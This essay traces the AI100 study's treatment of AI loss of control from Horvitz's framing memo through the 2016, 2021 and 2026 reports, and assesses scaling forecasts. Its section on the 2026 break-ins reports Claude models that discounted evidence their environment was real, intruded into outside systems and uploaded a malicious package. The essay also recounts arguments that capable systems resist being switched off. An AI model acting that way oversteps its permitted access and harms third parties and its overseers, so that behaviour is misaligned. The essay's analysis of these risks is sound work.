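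Grosz's 2015 slides suggest how the committee first weighed the topics. "Safety and autonomy" had its own slide, on which she called it "fundamentally hard" to guarantee the behaviour of systems that interact with people. Loss of control was in the list of 18 but had no separate slide, and it reappeared only as something people were anxious about. But she asked one group in the audience to think of a costly or catastrophic outcome of AI and how researchers might make it less likely.

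### Delays and missed opportunities

Near the start of the memo, Horvitz had written that researchers had built prototypes of clear value for healthcare, education and transport, but that these were not widely used. He argued that the delay was costing money and causing deaths. Grosz's examples included systems that predict infections in hospital patients and systems that alert distracted drivers. Horvitz concluded that delays and missed opportunities would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

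This is quite plausible as a statement about 2014, when hospital errors and road accidents were killing many people every year and no AI system was close to escaping human control. It is much less convincing as a judgement about a century. If a hospital adopts a useful system five years late, the harm is serious but stops once the system is in place, whereas people might never recover from a permanent loss of control. To compare the two, Horvitz would have needed at least a rough probability of such a loss of control, and he gave none. He also reached his conclusion before any Study Panel had looked at the question.

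The 2009 panel had offered reassurance on the grounds that loss of control was unlikely. Horvitz now made a new comparison, arguing that the harm from using too little AI was greater. Someone could accept his argument and still think loss of control was fairly likely in the long run, as long as it was far enough away.

Horvitz's account of the Asilomar meeting also changed. In the memo he recalled that participants were optimistic about AI's value, but left out their scepticism about an intelligence explosion. By December 2016 his slides listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's findings. This later account is probably closer to what happened at the meeting, since David McAllester expected a singularity, but it differs from the message the chairs published in 2009.

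### Horvitz on loss of control since 2014

When Stanford announced AI100, Horvitz told The New York Times that he was unconvinced by recent warnings that superintelligent machines were about to escape human control. He said that loss of control "scares people" and that scientists should keep monitoring the technology instead of dismissing the claims. Sebastian Thrun, who had been on the 2009 panel, was less reassuring in the same article: "A few humans might still be 'in charge,' but less and less so." Picciano's *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!* reproduced parts of the article.

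Horvitz was firmer in January 2015, in a video for an award he had received. *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, a BBC report, quoted him on the prospect of losing control of certain kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He reasoned that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use, but he offered no argument that the systems would be safe if people were careless. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates took a different view that same week. He expected AI to become a concern a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs, and said he didn't understand "why some people are not concerned", according to The Robot Report.

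By September, Horvitz was putting more weight on research. He and Thomas Dietterich, a 2009 panel member who was then president of AAAI, wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks "to be very small and far in the future". Linn (2015) quoted the passage in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*. "Any pathway" includes ways of losing control that don't need an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Dietterich still thought near-term problems, such as programming errors and cyberattacks, needed more intense work.

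In *AI, people, and society*, a 2017 editorial in Science, Horvitz quoted Isaac Asimov's view that the answer to dangerous knowledge is to learn "how to handle it safely". Handling AI safely became harder as researchers came to understand less about how their systems worked. Horvitz had trained on Bayesian networks, which represent a system's beliefs as a diagram of probabilities that a person can read. In the Masters of Scale interview *Flourishing in the age of AI*, he remembered that as a time when "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing". He said the power of deep neural networks had surprised him and many of his colleagues. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he wrote that these networks' abilities were emerging faster than researchers' understanding of the principles behind them.

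Horvitz has remained hopeful about AI. At MIT in October 2025, he argued that it could help people live healthier lives if they made the right choices, and predicted that in 50 years today's transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, would look like "a Franklin stove" (The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025)).

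In June 2026, Horvitz went further than he had in 2015. In a *Science* editorial, he and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, warned that without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible, people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quoted the sentence and summarised a related concern that AI systems may learn which fears and needs shape people's preferences, and that systems designed to win approval could gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism.

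If people can't guide the systems they depend on, they have lost much of their control, even if no machine ever resists them. This loss resembles the slow path in the framing memo more than a sudden intelligence explosion. Horvitz did not say he now expects it to happen. In both 2015 and 2026 he thought the outcome depended on human effort, but in 2015 he was confident that people would make the effort, and by 2026 he thought they were running out of time. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, one reason for the hurry is that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends.

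## What the three AI100 reports said about loss of control and long-term risk

In his framing memo, Horvitz asked whether a superintelligence could escape human control and what research would make that less likely. The first two AI100 Study Panels gave the subject a few sentences each. The third panel reported in November 2026, and one of its twelve main findings was that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" had started to emerge.

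### 2016: no imminent threat

In September 2016, Peter Stone's panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so in the near future. It also thought that near-term systems were unlikely to choose by themselves to harm people, although people could use them to do harm.

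This was right about 2016. But in the overview that followed, the panel wrote that there was no race of superhuman robots on the horizon "or probably even possible", and gave no argument for the claim that they were probably impossible. Whether superhuman machines are possible matters a great deal to a study meant to run for a century. The panel noted that computers already beat people at some tasks, such as scheduling an airport's flights, so it presumably meant something closer to the robots in films.

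The reason about long-term goals is also weaker than it seems, because a machine can do damage while pursuing a short-term goal that someone gave it. Russell and colleagues had already argued in their paper on research priorities that a capable system has a reason to resist being switched off, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. That argument applies even if the machine has no lasting intentions of its own.

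The panel's better reason for thinking that loss of control was far off was that AI systems were narrow. It found no "general purpose" AI in the approaches it considered. Each application took years of research and had to be built specially for its task. In their 2018 retrospective, Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction". They gave the example of a self-driving car, which needed quite different algorithms from a machine that folds laundry, although people are tempted to think the same technology could do both.

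A program that can only drive is unlikely to outwit the people who want to turn it off, so this was decent evidence at the time. But it applied only to the methods of 2016, and researchers had more general ones well before 2030, the year the panel was asked to look ahead to. Language models now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions without a separate research programme for each.

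The panel also wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" but gets better little by little. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seemed sudden to most of the public, although the research behind it had been more gradual. The panel expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon, and thought city-dwellers would own fewer cars as a result. Ten years later, most people in a typical North American city still drive themselves. The panel was too optimistic about this specialised application and too pessimistic about general systems.

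### What the choice of a city left out

Grosz and Stone write that the Standing Committee chose cities because many AI technologies were likely to come together in people's lives there. The committee limited the study to North America because the panel didn't have time to consider how much cities differ around the world.

The panel then picked eight areas: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, work and entertainment. It looked 15 years back and 15 years ahead in each. At its last meeting, in July, members chose the main messages to print in the margins of the report. Grosz and Stone later listed about ten of these messages, and none is about superintelligence or loss of control.

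The panel left out military uses of AI because they had little to do with city life, and the Standing Committee said the omission was not meant to play down their importance.

The other omissions are harder to see. All eight areas are places where people use AI products. The usual arguments about loss of control concern other things, such as AI systems that help design better ones, software that can break into computers, and companies or countries that cut corners to stay ahead of each other. A panel could study areas like healthcare and transportation carefully without coming across any of these.

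Grosz and Stone also wrote that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. This is a sensible way to write a guide for the public, but it meant the panel decided in advance whether the pessimists' views were excessive, which was one of the questions Horvitz had wanted someone to investigate.

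In its policy advice, the panel worried more about too much fear of AI than too little. It called inappropriate regulation "a tragic mistake" and warned that a fearful society might slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder safety research. It still wanted governments to acquire technical expertise in AI and to see more spending on research into fairness, security, privacy and effects on society.

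The report reached policymakers. Grosz and Stone mention coverage in The New York Times and on the BBC, workshops by the White House science office that the report helped shape, and an invitation for Stone to speak when Finland's prime minister announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. So the panel's choice of subject probably affected what some governments thought was worth discussing.

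### 2021: control as one danger among many

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the second panel, which wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman and colleagues, 2021). The panel had more members from outside computer science than the first, including the legal scholars Ifeoma Ajunwa and Gillian Hadfield, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. It was also the first to answer AI100's standing questions, so it didn't have to limit itself to a city, as the earlier panel had.

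One question was about the prospects for more general AI. Littman's panel answered that the field was still far from fully general systems, but had made important progress towards systems that could learn without people labelling examples, solve problems from many different domains without extensive retraining for each, and apply what they had learned on one task to a new one. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already did some of this. It had learned by predicting text and could attempt tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do.

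The 2016 panel had said that general AI did not exist, but the second panel described parts of it that researchers were starting to build.

Another question was about the most pressing dangers of AI, and the panel began its answer with control. It wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems became more concerning as the systems grew more capable and society built them into its infrastructure. It mentioned new research on systems that depend less on explicit objectives, which people can easily specify wrongly, as in the robot vacuum cleaner example. It also mentioned machines that could spy on people or kill them on a large scale.

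It discussed loss of control first but devoted nearly all of the answer to what it saw as subtler dangers that already existed. These included treating AI as a cure for every social problem, relying on statistics to make decisions about justice, spreading disinformation, and discriminating against patients in medicine.

The word "pressing" partly explains this. Someone can think that loss of control would be far worse than biased medical software and still call the software more pressing, because it is harming patients now. But the panel didn't say whether it saw things this way. Like the 2009 and 2016 panels, it didn't estimate how likely a serious loss of control was or when one might happen. Readers deciding how much money or effort to put into preventing it would have learned only that experts were somewhat more concerned than before.

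### 2026: "now emerging"

Michael Wooldridge's panel published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Its 12 members included Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh, who had also been on Littman's panel. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

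*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main takeaways. The tenth is that risks people used to regard as "pure science fiction" have started to appear, and that older ethical concerns also need more attention. Eight years earlier, Grosz and Stone had used the term "science fiction" for general-purpose AI.

The tenth takeaway doesn't name the risks, and "emerging" could mean anything from a few worrying laboratory results to serious accidents. None of the twelve takeaways mentions superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, but they also don't offer the kind of reassurance that the 2009 and 2016 panels did. This lack of reassurance is probably the clearest sign of how far expert opinion had moved.

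The panel was more specific about cybersecurity. Its sixth takeaway is that people can abuse AI to attack computers, and that powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm in the real world. The first danger is close to what the Asilomar panel said about criminals and malware in 2009. The second is nearer to loss of control, because a system could cause harm by doing something nobody wanted. According to Constantin, the panel also noted that AI systems had found serious security flaws in code.

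The first panel had left out military AI, but Wooldridge's panel gave it a separate takeaway, writing that it had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". This raises a question of control that has little to do with superintelligence. If a weapon has to react faster than a person can, the commander may have to choose between slowing it down and letting it decide. A commander who lets it decide gives up some control, which may be rational if the enemy has done the same.

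The panel's eleventh takeaway is that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and that there is little international consensus about what to do. Stone's panel had mainly feared in 2016 that governments would regulate badly, but by 2026 their inability to agree on what to regulate seemed to be the greater problem.

It also found that the public had had little say in how AI was developed, though AI was changing billions of lives. A Financial Times article on "handoverism", summarised by Stanford HAI, reported the panel's argument that people should treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice, not as inevitable. The argument is relevant to gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another without ever deciding to hand over all of them.

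### The break-ins of 2026

In 2009, warnings about loss of control came largely from outside AI research. By September 2026, the AI industry itself was issuing them, and they had revived the debate over whether advanced models could escape human control, ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026).

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were taking cybersecurity tests at the time. Testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

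Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against what their developers wanted, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The set-up was faulty, since the models had been told to attack computers and given false information about which ones were real, but Anthropic didn't accept that as a full excuse. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases.

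These incidents fell far short of the "large-scale loss of control" that the 2009 Asilomar panel doubted, so they don't prove the panel wrong. The damage was limited, the models were running in tests that the company could end, and they weren't trying to stay out of anyone's reach. The incidents also don't meet the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

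But they undermine the reason Stone's panel gave in 2016. As far as anyone knows, the models had no self-sustaining long-term goals. They had a short task and kept working on it after seeing signs that they should stop. This is roughly the kind of failure Russell and colleagues had worried about, though in a mild form, since the models did not resist being switched off. If a much more capable model behaved the same way, its lack of long-term goals would not be very reassuring.

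The incidents also show why testing is difficult. A developer has to give a model dangerous tasks to find out whether it is dangerous, and the test is safe only if the model can't get out of the test environment. A model that has learned to expect simulations may treat a real system as another simulation.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged loss-of-control incidents. Allegations in a new lawsuit are not good evidence of what happened, but the case raises a problem that Stone's panel had noted in the margin of its report. The panel wrote that when an AI application does something that would be a crime if a person did it, courts will have to "puzzle through whom to hold accountable". The ethics subgroup at Asilomar had raised much the same problem in 2009. This forecast has proved more accurate than most of what either panel wrote about control.

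### Is scaling running out?

The 2026 panel also considered how quickly AI is improving, which partly determines how soon people might lose control. Its first takeaway was that scaling, or building AI with ever more computing power and data, had driven the main advances of the past five years but was now running into constraints. Constantin reports two of them: new high-quality data is getting scarce, and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason about each question.

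Littman and colleagues on the 2021 panel had similarly written that general-purpose learning methods were running into limits, including available computing power and data, and that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". They expected researchers to need more hand-coded methods. ChatGPT appeared about 14 months later, and deep learning became even more dominant.

Wooldridge's panel knew this forecast had gone badly. Stanford HAI described a talk in which Wooldridge reviewed the 2021 predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far researchers could get by scaling the transformer. One likely answer is that the obstacles in 2021 were real but temporary. Companies spent far more on computing than academics were used to, and some of the weaknesses that seemed to require a different approach shrank as the models grew. The 2016 panel had made a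 related mistake when it assumed that AI would keep needing a special design for each task.

On 22 November, 12 days after the panel reported, OpenAI published evidence on the new forecast, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

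That is surprising, because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. These laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to past models. In a simple version,

L = E + k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, E is a floor that more computing can't get below, and k and α are constants. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Each doubling of computing then closes about 3.4% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. If a company used four times as much computing each year, it would close about 6.7% of the gap in the first year and slightly less, in absolute terms, every year after that.

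To close the gap seven times as fast in that first year, the company would need about 300,000 times as much computing power instead of four times as much, which no company could buy. So if the formula is anywhere near right, most of the acceleration must have come from something else. Better algorithms are the obvious candidate. Better training data is another, especially if it resembled the code that OpenAI used for the measurement.

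This makes the panel's claim look partly right. The panel expected smarter algorithms to matter more, and they may be what produced the acceleration. High-quality data may also be scarce. But a shortage of data or computing only slows progress if researchers don't find ways to get more out of what they have, and researchers at OpenAI seem to have found some. The panel also expected the frontier to move towards reasoning, with models doing more of their work when someone uses them, but pretraining is speeding up as well.

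METR's figure doesn't show that the whole field has sped up sevenfold, because it covers one company's models and one kind of text, and a model that predicts code better isn't equally better at everything. But it is strong evidence against reading the panel's first takeaway as a sign that AI progress is about to slow down, as people might after seeing a headline about scaling "running out of road".

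The panel avoided drawing that conclusion. In its last takeaway, it wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be today, and that if the pace continued, the next five years should be just as surprising. According to Constantin, it added that the report would be "out of date by the time you read it". The report's discussion of pretraining was out of date in less than two weeks. The next regular report is not due until about 2031.
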